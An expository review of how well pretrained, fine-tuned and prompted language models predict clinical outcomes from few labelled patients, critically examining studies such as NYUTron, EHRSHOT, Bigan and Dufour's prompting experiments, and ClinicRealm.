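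Each task was a multiple-choice question about a note. The researchers tested the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on these questions at intervals during pretraining, without giving them any labelled examples. Scores on ordinary reading-comprehension tests rose during training, but AUROCs on the five hospital tasks stayed near or below 0.5 throughout. General instruction tuning didn't help either, which suggests that the unfamiliar question format wasn't the only problem.

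Much larger general models did only somewhat better without labels. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, scored between 0.604 and 0.711 on four of the tasks and 0.942 on deaths in hospital. GPT-4o averaged 0.595, but the researchers could only estimate its probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting the answers, which gives many patients the same estimate. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. Other zero-shot experiments, covered with the prompting studies, had different results.

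After fine-tuning on each task's labels, the 1-billion-weight Lang1 model averaged 0.852 across the five tasks. A 70-billion-weight general model fine-tuned with LoRA averaged 0.805, and a general model of Lang1's size averaged 0.724.

The team fine-tuned models on between 100 and 362,259 discharge notes labelled for readmission. Lang1 outperformed Bio-Medical-Llama-3.2-1B, a general model of the same size with extra pretraining on published biomedical text, at every number of labelled notes. Its lead was largest, 0.179, at 100 notes. Lang1 scored about 0.77 with all the labels. If it scored no higher than that with 100 notes, the biomedical model scored at most about 0.59, which is not far from guessing. Pretraining on biomedical literature is evidently a poor substitute for pretraining on hospital notes when labels are this scarce.

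Pretraining still helped at the other end of the curve. With all 362,259 labels, Lang1's AUROC was 0.047 higher than that of the same network without pretraining. (An earlier version of the paper under the same title, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), put the gap at 0.070.)

Lang1 was also well calibrated on all five tasks when fine-tuned on the full training sets, which for readmission contained 362,259 notes. For smaller subsets, the paper's main text reports AUROC but not calibration, so these results don't show how well calibrated a model trained on 100 notes would be. The pre-eclampsia simulation gives reason to expect much worse calibration.

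When labels for one outcome are scarce, a model can be fine-tuned on labels for another. The 2025 version gives AUROCs for Lang1 after fine-tuning on one task and testing on another. For deaths in hospital, Lang1's AUROC was 0.56 without fine-tuning and 0.84 after fine-tuning on readmission alone. But it was only 0.47 after fine-tuning on length of stay, and 0.30 after fine-tuning on insurance refusals. An AUROC of 0.30 means that patients who died tended to get lower predicted risks than those who lived. Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern by how the outcomes depend on each other. A hospital would still need labelled deaths to find out whether fine-tuning on another outcome had made its predictions of death better or worse.

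Fine-tuning Lang1 on notes from New York improved its readmission predictions at a Boston hospital almost as much as fine-tuning on the Boston hospital's own notes. Lang1 scored 0.516 without fine-tuning, 0.664 after fine-tuning on the New York notes, and 0.677 after fine-tuning on about 37,000 of the Boston notes. Neither fine-tuned score is impressive.

Pretraining requires computing power and unlabelled text. The 1-billion model took 64 high-end processors about 30 days to pretrain and cost roughly $180,000. The team also found that models which assigned higher probability to the correct answers before fine-tuning tended to do better after it, especially with few labels. A hospital could use this finding to choose between existing models before fine-tuning any of them, although the comparison covered only a few models.

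### What the labels teach

Suppose a discharge note describes a woman with heart failure who has stopped taking furosemide, a diuretic. A model pretrained on millions of such notes has learned to predict what else they contain, such as swollen ankles and breathlessness. It therefore gives her note an embedding close to those of notes about other patients with poorly controlled heart failure, even if their doctors used different words. A model without this pretraining would have to learn from the labels that "stopped her furosemide" and "not taking diuretics" mean nearly the same thing.

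If a patient returns to the hospital three weeks after discharge, her return is recorded in a later note, not in her original one. NYUTron's pretraining handled each note separately, so it did not link the two. Labels supply that link. They also reflect anything particular to the hospital, such as how early its wards discharge patients and whether anyone calls them afterwards.

This would explain why Lang1 could be close to chance before fine-tuning and far ahead of a similar model after 100 labelled notes. A hundred examples are enough to set only a few weights from scratch, so a network with a billion weights can't have learned much medicine from them. More likely, it learned which of the distinctions it already made between patients were related to readmission, and in which direction.

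The exceptions also fit this explanation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general models predict deaths well because their training text includes published papers and case reports that link clinical findings to death. DeepSeek R1 did worst at predicting from admission notes whether a New York insurer would refuse a claim, a subject on which little is published. The explanation is still inferred from scores, since none of these experiments examined the networks' internal workings.

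### Tasks that level off early

If labels mainly supply a missing connection, a task should need fewer of them when the text nearly states the answer. Villena and colleagues compared two tasks that differ in this way by fine-tuning models on growing shares of the referrals on Chile's public waiting list. Models came close to their maximum performance with the smallest amounts of training data when deciding whether a referral concerned a condition that the law requires the health service to treat within a set time. On the second task, choosing among 48 medical specialties, performance kept rising almost in a straight line as training data increased. However, the full datasets contained 1.7 million and 3.4 million labelled referrals, so even 1% would be at least 17,000.

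The same study prompted the general models Llama 2 and Llama 3 with five examples. Scores are macro F1, which averages each class's F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) with equal weight. On the legal question, fine-tuned models reached 0.89 and the better prompted model reached 0.57. The gap was much smaller on specialties, where fine-tuned models reached 0.54 and Llama 3 reached 0.49. Villena and colleagues conclude that prompting is not ready for clinical tasks. But coming within 0.05 on specialties with five examples is a good result for Llama 3, since the fine-tuned models had millions of labels.

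*Small or Large?* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three tasks in classifying pathology reports from British Columbia's cancer registry. It also tested further pretraining on a million of the registry's unlabelled reports. The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Model | Must the tumour be registered? (40,000 labels) | Which of 19 tumour groups? (16,000 labels) | Which of 6 leukaemia types? (1,000 labels) |
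|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (general text), fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa with further local pretraining, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| GatorTron (clinical text), fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GatorTron with further local pretraining, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Mistral NeMo (general, 12 billion weights), zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Local pretraining made no difference to GatorTron on the two larger tasks and raised its score by 0.11 on the smallest. This agrees with NYUTron's results, where local text also mattered most when labels were few. The GatorTron comparison is weaker evidence than a learning curve, because the three tasks differ in difficulty as well as in number of labels, and the paper gives one score per model with no spread across runs.

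Gondara and colleagues (2025) recommend fine-tuning a small model over using a large one zero-shot. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reached a similar conclusion after small clinical models fine-tuned on limited labels beat larger general models given examples in the prompt. The leukaemia results from 2025 support this less clearly, because Mistral NeMo with no labels scored higher than RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,000 reports. Gondara and colleagues ran Mistral NeMo on a single desktop graphics card, and much stronger models are available now.

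Two other reading tasks seem to need far fewer labels. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (2026) introduces PECertainty, which sorts scan reports by whether the radiologist was sure that the patient had a blood clot in the lungs, sure that they did not, or unsure. The whole dataset is 173 reports, 138 for training and 35 for testing. PECertainty gets more out of them by training on pairs:

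1. Pair up the training reports, and adjust the language model so that two reports of the same class get similar embeddings and two of different classes get dissimilar ones.
2. Train a small classifier on the resulting embeddings.

Ten reports from each of the three classes make 435 pairs, of which 135 are from the same class. One report from each class makes only three pairs, none from the same class, so the first step has very little data. Macro F1 generally rose with the number of pairs. It was 0.24 with one report per class, 0.34 with three, 0.87 with five, 0.80 with ten and 0.92 with all 138. Labelling every test report "sure that they did not" would have scored 0.26.

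The test set is too small to confirm the apparent threshold at five examples per class. It has only six unsure reports and six definite positives, so changing one answer moves the recall for that class by 17 percentage points. The 95% interval at ten examples per class, 0.59 to 0.94, comes from resampling the test reports, so it doesn't include the variation from which training reports the researchers drew.

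In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning failed with BioBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical articles. After fine-tuning on all 138 reports, it had an accuracy of 0.66 and a macro F1 of 0.26, the same scores it would get by calling every report a definite negative. ClinicalBERT, a closely related model pretrained on hospital notes, scored 0.87 with the same labels. Lang1 and the biomedical Llama showed the same contrast on a very different task.

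At a second hospital, PECertainty's accuracy was 0.90, but it identified only half of the 64 uncertain reports and labelled the rest as certain. That is a poor result for a model meant to flag uncertain reports for doctors. It also labelled at least one clearly positive report a definite negative. Missing a clot in the lungs can be fatal, and the paper advises against using the model alone to rule out the disease.

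The other task is assigning diagnosis codes to discharge records. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous International Classification of Diseases Coding Using Pretrained Language Models*, did this for 13 heart conditions in Chinese hospital records. They continued a model's pretraining on 575,632 unlabelled notes, mostly from the same cardiology service, then fine-tuned it on random samples of 1 to 4,000 labelled records. Performance levelled off at about 500 labelled records.

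That is 500 records in total, or 38 per condition on average, but some conditions were much more common than others. Each condition was guaranteed only 50 cases among the 9,337 labelled records, and one with exactly 50 would appear about three times in a random sample of 500. Zhuang and colleagues found that codes with fewer cases tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the common conditions, so it can level off while the model is still bad at the rare ones.

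### From a common outcome to a rare disease

A hospital that wants to predict celiac disease can compare its data with NYUTron's learning curve more fairly by counting positive cases than by counting all labels. If the 100-note subsets had the usual readmission rate, they included about 11 readmitted patients. For an outcome with a prevalence of 1%, finding 11 cases takes about 1,100 notes. Measured by positive cases, the 48 celiac patients correspond to roughly 440 notes on the curve, where NYUTron matched the simple model.

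Hiding labels also leaves the notes themselves available for pretraining. When Jiang and colleagues cut NYUTron's labels to 100, its pretraining data still included notes on thousands of people who had been readmitted. With a rare disease, unlabelled notes are scarce too, and with a new one there are none. Pretraining made small numbers of labels more useful in all of these experiments, but it would help less with such diseases.

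The error could also be in the opposite direction. Patients return to hospital for hundreds of reasons, many of them unrelated to anything in the discharge note, and NYUTron reached only 0.80 even with 392,336 labels. A rare disease may have a few distinctive signs that a model could learn from a dozen patients, but random subsets of readmissions can't show which diseases are like that.

Researchers could measure the shape of NYUTron's learning curve only because readmission is common enough to provide thousands of positive test cases. The largest reported gain in AUROC was 0.073, from 100 labels to 1,000, which is smaller than the standard error of a single AUROC on the celiac test set.

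## Few-shot tests on coded health records

EHRSHOT, the Stanford benchmark that includes the celiac task, is closer to the problem hospitals face than NYUTron's readmission task is, because it has rare outcomes and few labels. But some of its test sets are tiny, so researchers tend to report averages over several tasks, and a ranking that holds on average may not hold for a particular disease.

### How the benchmark works

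The records contain no notes. Each of the 6,739 patients is a dated list of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and lab results, about 41.6 million entries in all. Wornow and colleagues defined 15 tasks in four groups:

- **Hospital operations (3 tasks):** a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and transfer to intensive care.
- **Lab results (5):** whether the next result will be abnormal, for example showing anaemia or too much potassium.
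- **New diagnoses (6):** a first diagnosis of high blood pressure, high blood fats, heart attack, pancreatic cancer, lupus or celiac disease within a year of leaving the hospital.
- **Chest X-rays (1):** which of 14 findings the report will mention.

For each task and each value of k, from 1 to 128, the test goes as follows:

1. Draw k positive and k negative examples from the training patients, and train the model on them with various settings.
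2. Draw another k positives and k negatives from the validation patients, and keep the settings that do best on them.
3. Test the model on all of the task's test examples, which are not balanced.
4. Repeat with new draws, five times in total, and average the scores.

An example here is a prediction made at one moment, so a patient who leaves the hospital three times can supply three of them.

### A pretrained record model against decision trees

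Wornow and colleagues compared two models. The first, CLMBR-T-base (CLMBR), is a language model for medical codes with 141 million weights, pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict each patient's next code. They kept its weights frozen, used it to turn each record into 768 numbers, and trained a logistic regression head on those numbers with the labelled examples. The second model, gradient-boosted trees, has no pretraining and uses counts of how often each code appears in the record. Each code also counts towards its broader categories, so type 1 diabetes counts as diabetes too.

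CLMBR had a higher average AUROC than the trees in all four groups of tasks up to k = 64, though neither model learned much at k = 1. Above k = 64, the trees overtook CLMBR on new diagnoses.

Wornow and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. The first is that predicting the next code is poor preparation for predicting a diagnosis up to a year away. The second is that a few codes may be closely tied to some diagnoses. If doctors nearly always order a certain antibody test before diagnosing celiac disease, for example, a tree needs only the count for that test, which it will learn to use given enough examples. CLMBR's head has to recover the same signal from 768 numbers that summarize the patient's whole record. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

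The comparison at small k is also uneven. Diagnoses are recorded as codes, so a model trained to predict codes has been trained to predict diagnoses. CLMBR was pretrained on 70% of Stanford's database, which includes the benchmark's training patients but not its validation or test patients. It had therefore probably been trained on the celiac codes of the 48 training patients, and of many other celiac patients, before it received any labelled examples. A hospital could legitimately do the same for a known disease, but not for a new one.

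### What k = 64 costs

A 64-shot model sounds as if it needs 64 patients, but training and choosing settings together take 256 labelled examples, 128 of them positive.

If 1% of patients have the outcome, a hospital has to review the charts of about 6,400 randomly chosen patients, on average, to find 64 positives, and about 12,800 to find 128. To be 95% sure of finding 64, it would have to review nearly 7,800. At five minutes a chart, reviewing 6,400 takes more than 500 hours. The review would also produce over 6,300 labelled negatives, but the protocol would use only 64 of them for training.

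When the label is a diagnosis code, a database search replaces the chart review, and the limit is how many cases exist. For celiac disease, Stanford had too few:

| Celiac examples | Positive patients | Distinct positive examples | Positives needed at k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 48 | 62 | 64 |
| Validation | 8 | 11 | 64 |
| Test | 13 | 21 | all 21 |

When there are too few positives, the protocol repeats them. At k = 64, it repeats two positives in the training set, which hardly matters, but each positive in the validation set appears about six times. Only 201 of the 256 examples across both sets are distinct, and the 73 distinct positives come from 56 people.

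Repeated examples add no information. In training, copying one example gives it more weight, and copying all of them several times has the same effect as weakening the penalty on the regression's coefficients. In validation, the choice of settings still depends on how well the model ranks the same eight celiac patients.

The five runs of the experiment also share most of their positives. At k = 64, all five train on the same 62 positives, so they differ almost entirely in their negatives. At k = 48, any two runs share about 37 of their 48 positives on average. Similar scores across the five runs are therefore poor evidence that a different group of celiac patients would have produced a similar model.

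### General text models and better trees

Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether a model needs pretraining on medical codes. They replaced each code with its name and listed the most recent occurrence of each one. They gave this list to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general text model with 8 billion weights, along with an instruction naming the task, such as "has the patient celiac disease". As with CLMBR, they used the labels to train only the head.

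With all the training labels, the text model's average AUROC was 0.769, the same as CLMBR's. The text model had not been pretrained on Stanford's records, but it took almost 22 hours to process the benchmark, while CLMBR took six minutes on the same hardware. Joining the two models' embeddings raised the average to 0.788, so each probably contained information that the other lacked.

The most important change may have been to the trees. Hegselmann and colleagues gave them lab values, other recorded values, and the time since each code, which raised the trees' average from 0.719 to 0.777. Both pretrained models averaged 0.05 higher than the original trees but slightly lower than the improved ones.

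The improved trees also strengthen the evidence for the reversal on new diagnoses. With all the labels, the original trees scored 0.719 on that group and CLMBR scored 0.707, a difference well within the margin of error. The improved trees scored 0.758, and their lead of 0.051 over CLMBR is nearly twice its standard error, even if the two models' errors are treated as independent.

The pretrained text model still did better than the improved trees when labels were few. At k = 8, it was significantly better on eight of the 15 tasks and significantly worse on none. Most of that advantage had gone by k = 64, when the text model was significantly better on one task and worse on two, with no significant difference on the other 12. The table shows its lead in AUROC over the improved trees on six tasks, with 95% intervals.

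| Task | Positive test patients | Lead at k = 8 | Lead at k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celiac disease | 13 | 0.009 (−0.262 to 0.232) | −0.029 (−0.138 to 0.100) |
| Lupus | 19 | 0.063 (−0.097 to 0.237) | 0.039 (−0.133 to 0.220) |
| Pancreatic cancer | 40 | 0.167 (0.074 to 0.259) | 0.011 (−0.042 to 0.071) |
| High blood pressure | 130 | 0.002 (−0.065 to 0.070) | 0.002 (−0.040 to 0.045) |
| High blood fats | 133 | 0.076 (0.011 to 0.141) | 0.020 (−0.021 to 0.063) |
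| Anaemia | 1,151 | 0.032 (0.021 to 0.043) | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.011) |

At k = 8, the leads on pancreatic cancer and anaemia remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the lead on high blood fats does not. For celiac disease, the data are compatible with either model being much better. The comparison with CLMBR on celiac disease is also inconclusive, since the text model was 0.101 ahead at k = 64, with an interval from 0.080 behind to 0.257 ahead.

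With all the labels, a gap of 0.009 on anaemia was statistically significant, but a gap of 0.130 on celiac disease was not. Every significant difference between the text model and either CLMBR or the trees was on a lab or X-ray task. The trees did better on new diagnoses as a group, but none of the differences on individual diagnoses was significant. A hospital choosing a model for one rare disease therefore has to rely on averages over other diseases, which may not hold for its own.

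Even these intervals are too narrow for that hospital. Hegselmann and colleagues averaged the predictions from the five training runs before comparing models, so the intervals include the uncertainty from the choice of test patients but not training patients.

The text model had a clearer advantage on records from another country. The researchers repeated the tests on 387,464 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, predicting death, hospital admission and 23 diseases within a year. The text model can use any code that has a name, but CLMBR recognizes only a fixed list of codes. After about two weeks of work, the researchers had matched 16% of the British codes to that list, covering a quarter of the recorded events.

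With all the labels, the text model averaged 0.751 and CLMBR 0.736. The text model was significantly better on six of the 25 tasks and worse on none. When it was limited to the codes that CLMBR could use, its average fell to 0.743 and it was significantly better on two tasks. About half of its small advantage therefore came from using more of the record.

### Fine-tuning on the same tasks

Hegselmann and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune the text model and a related model that answers "Yes" or "No". At k = 128, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.717 and 0.719, compared with 0.733 for the frozen text model. At k = 8, the fine-tuned text model scored only 0.573. Adding two examples to the yes-or-no model's prompt raised its score only from 0.611 to 0.636, and using four or six examples did not improve it further.

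Lab results are a large exception to the averages. At k = 128, the fine-tuned yes-or-no model scored 0.848 on them and the frozen text model scored 0.770, with intervals that don't overlap. A patient's record often includes earlier lab values, which are a good guide to the next one, so the fine-tuned model may mainly have learned to find them. On new diagnoses, the two models scored about the same, at 0.711 and 0.702.

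Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-R1*, first trained their models on millions of examples from a Boston hospital, covering 42 tasks. They then fine-tuned the smallest version, with 1.7 billion weights, on 1 to 128 examples from each Stanford task. On new diagnoses of high blood pressure at k = 16, it had an AUROC of 0.659, compared with 0.511 for Qwen3-1.7B, the general model it was built from. The test set had only 130 positive patients, but the gap is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

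The choice of baseline limits what this result shows. An AUROC of 0.511 is close to guessing, and the few-shot comparison includes neither CLMBR nor tree-based models. Liao and colleagues also cite this result as an example of where the gap on diagnoses was widest. The gap narrowed with more examples, which they attribute to general models having already learned a lot about diseases.

On hospital operations and lab results, the gap widened instead. By k = 128, the average over all the tasks was 0.747 for EHR-R1 and 0.600 for Qwen3-1.7B. But EHR-R1's training on Boston data used labels too, including ones for readmission, length of stay and transfers between departments. It had already learned tasks similar to Stanford's operational ones from far more than 128 examples. Its results support borrowing labels from common outcomes, as Lang1's did for deaths in hospital. They are weaker evidence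 that 128 labels are enough when no similar outcome has labels to borrow.

### Balanced samples and real prevalence

Correcting risks estimated from a balanced sample requires the true prevalence, which can't be calculated from the benchmark. Wornow and colleagues selected patients so that each task would have enough positives, and they discarded many negatives. The benchmark's 1.3% prevalence for celiac disease is a result of this selection.

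EHRSHOT aimed for 128 positive patients in each part of the data and, for celiac disease, took as many as could be found. Its task list includes 69 patients with celiac disease, or about one in 53,000 of the 3.67 million patients in Stanford's database. Many of those 3.67 million never stayed in the hospital, so the rate among discharged patients must be higher, but it could easily be far below 1.3%. If it were 0.1%, finding 64 positives by random review would take 64,000 patients, and predicted risks corrected to 1.3% would still be about 13 times too high for low-risk patients.

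The negatives are unusual too. Wornow and colleagues reused patients already chosen for other tasks where possible, so the celiac negatives include people chosen because they developed lupus or pancreatic cancer. The average patient in the benchmark has 6,174 recorded events, compared with 706 in the full database. Celiac patients could be harder or easier to pick out from this group than from a hospital's ordinary discharges.

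Balance can also change which model performs better. UK Biobank's training data for rheumatic fever and rheumatic heart disease contain 51 positives among 119,047 people. In the balanced test at k = 64, which had to repeat some of the 51 positives, the text model and the trees were 0.004 apart. When Hegselmann and colleagues trained both on all 119,047 people, the text model led by 0.318 (interval 0.248 to 0.382). Almost all the added data were negatives, and Hegselmann and colleagues think the trees struggled with such extreme imbalance. A hospital that relied on the balanced result might have chosen the cheaper trees, trained them on all its records, and ended up with a much worse model.

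In *FoMoH*, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems. They tested six pretrained record models and conventional baselines on 14 tasks, using records from about 5.3 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. They kept the real proportion of positives in every task. For 11 diseases and acute conditions, they used validated definitions instead of diagnosis codes alone, and tested the models only on patients already at risk. Restricting the tests to these patients makes the tasks harder, because a model can't score well just by ranking elderly patients with heart disease above healthy 20-year-olds.

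Pang and colleagues also measured calibration and performance in subgroups, including patients who use more or less healthcare. Comparing these patients is especially important with coded records, because someone who rarely sees a doctor has few codes, and a model can give false reassurance by treating a short record as a sign of good health. But the study required at least two years of earlier records for its prediction tasks, which excludes patients who are new to the hospital.

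## Prompting a general model with ten to seventy patients

Hegselmann and colleagues gained little from putting labelled patients into a prompt, and stopped at six patients because full hospital records are long. Many small clinical datasets are far more compact. If each patient is a line of ten or twenty values, fifty patients fit easily into a prompt, and a general model's training may already cover what most of the values mean. Bigan and Dufour tested whether that training can make up for missing labels.

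### Bigan and Dufour's experiment

They used three datasets:

| Condition | What the model predicts | Patients | With the outcome | Values per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Death within 30 days | 1,205 | 191 (16%) | 20 |
| Stomach cancer | Spread to the lymph nodes | 462 | 258 (56%) | 8 |
| Acute leukaemia | The promyelocytic type rather than another myeloid type | 584 | 72 (12%) | 10 |

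The two language models were GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, and Llama 3.3 70B, whose training text ends in December 2023. The datasets came out between January 2024 and March 2025, so the models can't have memorised the patients, although their training text certainly covered the diseases.

Bigan and Dufour reversed the usual proportions of cross-validation, using the smaller share of patients for training and the larger share for testing. For the largest prompts, they drew 450 patients, divided them into nine groups of 50, and used each group in turn as the training set and the other 400 patients as the test set. For prompts of 10 and 20 patients, they also used nine training sets with no patients in common, each with 400 test patients. Using nine small training sets instead of one shows how much the result depends on which patients a hospital happens to have.

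The prompt listed each training patient's values by name, followed by the outcome, and ended with the new patient. The model output one category, such as "survives" or "dies". The baselines were logistic regression, two methods based on decision trees, and two newer models, TabPFN and TabICL. Like the language model, TabPFN and TabICL learn from examples without changing their weights, but they were pretrained on artificial tables that contained no medical knowledge.

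With ten patients in the prompt, the language models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94. The conventional models needed 50 labelled patients, about 40 more, to do as well on these tasks. The language models' lead over every conventional model was significant with 10 patients on all three datasets, and with 20 patients on sepsis and stomach cancer. With 50 patients, they no longer had a significant lead over every conventional model.

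The language models' AUROC also varied less across the nine training sets, with a standard deviation 2 to 15 times smaller than that of the conventional models. TabPFN matched or beat GPT-4o with some sets of ten patients, but not with most. For a single hospital, the language models' consistency may matter more than their higher average AUROC.

Bigan and Dufour gave each training set about the same share of deaths as the full dataset, so a set of ten sepsis patients includes only one or two who died. A hospital that picked ten sepsis patients at random would have an 18% chance of picking none who died.

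### Where the lead comes from

Bigan and Dufour then removed everything medical from the prompt. They renamed the values C0, C1 and so on, dropped the units, rescaled the numbers to have a mean of zero, and called the outcomes 0 and 1. Both language models then performed only as well as the conventional ones. The examples still contained the same statistical patterns, so the language models' earlier advantage must have come from what they had already learned about medicine.

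Removing only the units made no difference. Replacing the names with codes, or giving each value its neighbour's name, lowered the scores for sepsis and leukaemia to between those of the full and stripped prompts. These changes had little effect for stomach cancer, probably because entries such as "T2" are recognisable as tumour stages under any name. Wrong names lowered the scores more than codes did for sepsis but less for leukaemia, and Bigan and Dufour have no firm explanation for this difference.

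A language model trained on text about sepsis has learned that a high lactic acid level is a bad sign before it is given any patients, whereas logistic regression has to estimate this effect from one or two deaths. This prior knowledge would also explain the language model's consistency, since replacing ten patients with ten others changes little if the model already has the direction of each effect.

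But the same explanation makes it unclear how much the ten patients contribute. The smallest prompt had ten examples, so there is no zero-shot score for comparison. If the models would have done nearly as well with no examples, the experiment mainly measures medical knowledge rather than learning from few labels. Sepsis, stomach cancer and leukaemia all have a huge literature. For a disease that researchers have barely described, the full prompt might do little better than the stripped one.

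The data were also cleaner than a hospital's own. Bigan and Dufour removed 543 of the 1,410 patients in the original leukaemia dataset because a value was missing or recorded as zero. Both work for TinyPred, a Paris company whose business is making predictions from small datasets. Other researchers could check the result fairly easily, because the datasets are published and anyone can download Llama's weights.

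### Recalibrating with the same ten patients

The models' probabilities were very poor. Bigan and Dufour derived each patient's risk from the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, and nearly all the risks were close to 0 or 1. If a model gives only 0s and 1s, its Brier score equals its error rate. Giving every sepsis patient the average risk of 16% scores 0.133, so such a model would have to be right about 86.7% of patients to match it. These probabilities are also useless for deciding when to abstain. A rule that refers everyone with a risk between 10% and 90% would refer almost nobody, and a patient the model wrongly expects to survive would get a risk near zero.

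They tried three ways to correct the probabilities:

- **Platt calibration** passes the model's score through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers.
- **Isotonic calibration** fits a staircase that never goes down. Patients on the same step get the same risk, which creates ties and slightly lowers the AUROC.
- **Beta calibration** fits a more flexible curve with three adjustable numbers, a, b and c. It turns a raw probability p into 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c)). The logarithms spread out values that are crowded together near 0 and 1.

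Platt, isotonic and beta calibration all brought the Brier score to about the level of the best conventional models. They differed in net benefit, which Bigan and Dufour averaged over a plausible range of thresholds for each condition, such as 5% to 30% for death from sepsis. Isotonic and beta calibration did clearly better than Platt, which was worse than no correction on stomach cancer and leukaemia. Platt had squeezed the predicted risks into a narrow band. If every patient's predicted risk is between 45% and 55%, a doctor with a threshold of 40% would make the same decision for all of them. Bigan and Dufour preferred beta calibration overall.

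The correction used no extra patients. For each training patient, the model made a prediction with only the others in the prompt, and Bigan and Dufour then fitted the curve to those predictions. This method fails when the training set includes only one patient who died, because leaving that patient out produces a prompt with no deaths. Bigan and Dufour set the probability to 0.5 in that situation, so the curve includes no real prediction for a patient who died. With ten training patients, this would affect about four in ten of the sepsis sets and three in four of the leukaemia sets.

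Unsurprisingly, the results varied. Averaged over the nine training sets, GPT-4o with beta calibration was reasonably well calibrated, but the curves for individual sets were widely scattered. A hospital would get one of those curves and couldn't tell which. Adding patients barely raised the average net benefit, but it made the results much more consistent across training sets.

The recalibrated language models also had a higher net benefit than the conventional models, but the comparison was unfair. Bigan and Dufour acknowledge that they didn't recalibrate the conventional models. They had also trained three of those models with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which inflates its predicted probability, as a balanced sample does.

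### Thirteen out of fifteen

*Large Language Model Few-Shot Learning for Predicting Individual Treatment Response* (Ahn, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the most patients in a prompt. It reanalysed a trial of a mindfulness app for autistic adults with anxiety. Of the 73 people who completed the six-week programme, 32 responded, meaning their anxiety score fell by at least 7 points. With 70 examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting who would respond was 0.867, compared with 0.733 for a random forest, which the paper describes as superior performance.

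Using 70 of the 73 people as examples leaves three to test on. Ahn and colleagues ran the test five times, which makes 15 predictions. GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.867 is therefore 13 out of 15, only two more correct predictions than the 11 out of 15 behind the 0.733. The published confidence intervals also match these counts. If GPT-4o got all three people right in three rounds and two right in the other two, its interval would run from 0.640 to 1, as reported.

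The results for shorter prompts, which left more people to test on, show almost no difference:

| Examples | Predictions tested | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 265 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 30 | 215 | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| 40 | 165 | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| 50 | 115 | 0.765 | 0.756 |
| 60 | 65 | 0.785 | 0.754 |
| 70 | 15 | 0.867 | 0.733 |

The numbers of predictions follow from the total of 73 participants, and the reported accuracies are consistent with these numbers. With 60 examples, for instance, GPT-4o got 51 of 65 predictions right and the random forest got 49. Many of the predictions are about the same people in different rounds, so even 265 predictions are weaker evidence than predictions about 265 different people would be.

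Ahn and colleagues may also have used the test patients' outcomes when choosing the seven facts about each person that went into the prompt. They took these facts from the variables that mattered most in their earlier models, which they had fitted to all 73 people, and kept them fixed. Nothing in the paper indicates that they left out the test patients at this stage. Both models used the same seven facts, so this doesn't obviously favour GPT-4o, but it probably makes both look better than they would on new patients. When Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 or 100 facts, its accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.69 for every prompt of up to 60 examples, compared with 0.56 for always predicting "no response".

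Five of the seven facts are answers to questions about how anxious the person felt at the start. People who happen to be unusually anxious on the first day tend to score lower later, with or without an app. The original trial had a control group to allow for this, but the prediction task didn't, so the model may partly be predicting who would have become less anxious without the app.

### The dispute over general models

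Other researchers disagree about whether general models can predict outcomes at all without training. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could predict which inpatients would go home within a day and which emergency patients would move to intensive care within a day. They used private records from Vanderbilt University's medical centre for the first task and MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, for the second.

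GPT-4 had AUROCs of 0.629 and 0.602 without examples. Adding the five most similar labelled patients raised these to only 0.638 and 0.610, while gradient-boosted trees scored 0.847 and 0.894. The language models' stated probabilities were also poor. GPT-3.5 had a far better Brier score than GPT-4 on intensive care (0.06 against 0.219) although it ranked patients little better than chance, which can happen when an outcome is uncommon.

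In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 15 general and medical language models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that such models are now competitive for clinical prediction and especially promising when data are scarce. Their main evidence on scarce data is a test that used lab results and vital signs in MIMIC-IV to predict deaths in hospital. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.860. AdaCare, a neural network designed for hospital records, scored 0.800, the highest of the conventional models trained on ten patients, five of whom had died.

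This evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues call the 0.860 a zero-shot result, but the prompt contained example cases. Without them, GPT-4o scored 0.762, lower than AdaCare. The test set had 200 patients, 17 of whom died. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported standard deviations of 0.039 for GPT-4o and 0.063 for AdaCare. If the errors are independent, GPT-4o's lead of 0.06 over AdaCare with the example cases is smaller than its standard error.

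With so few patients, the comparison also depends heavily on which conventional model is used. In the 2024 version, the conventional models trained on ten patients scored from 0.558 to 0.800 on this task. In predicting deaths from COVID-19 at a hospital in Wuhan, two kinds of gradient boosting trained on ten patients scored 0.994 and 0.627. GPT-4o scored between 0.957 and 0.968 depending on the prompt, slightly below the first and far above the second.

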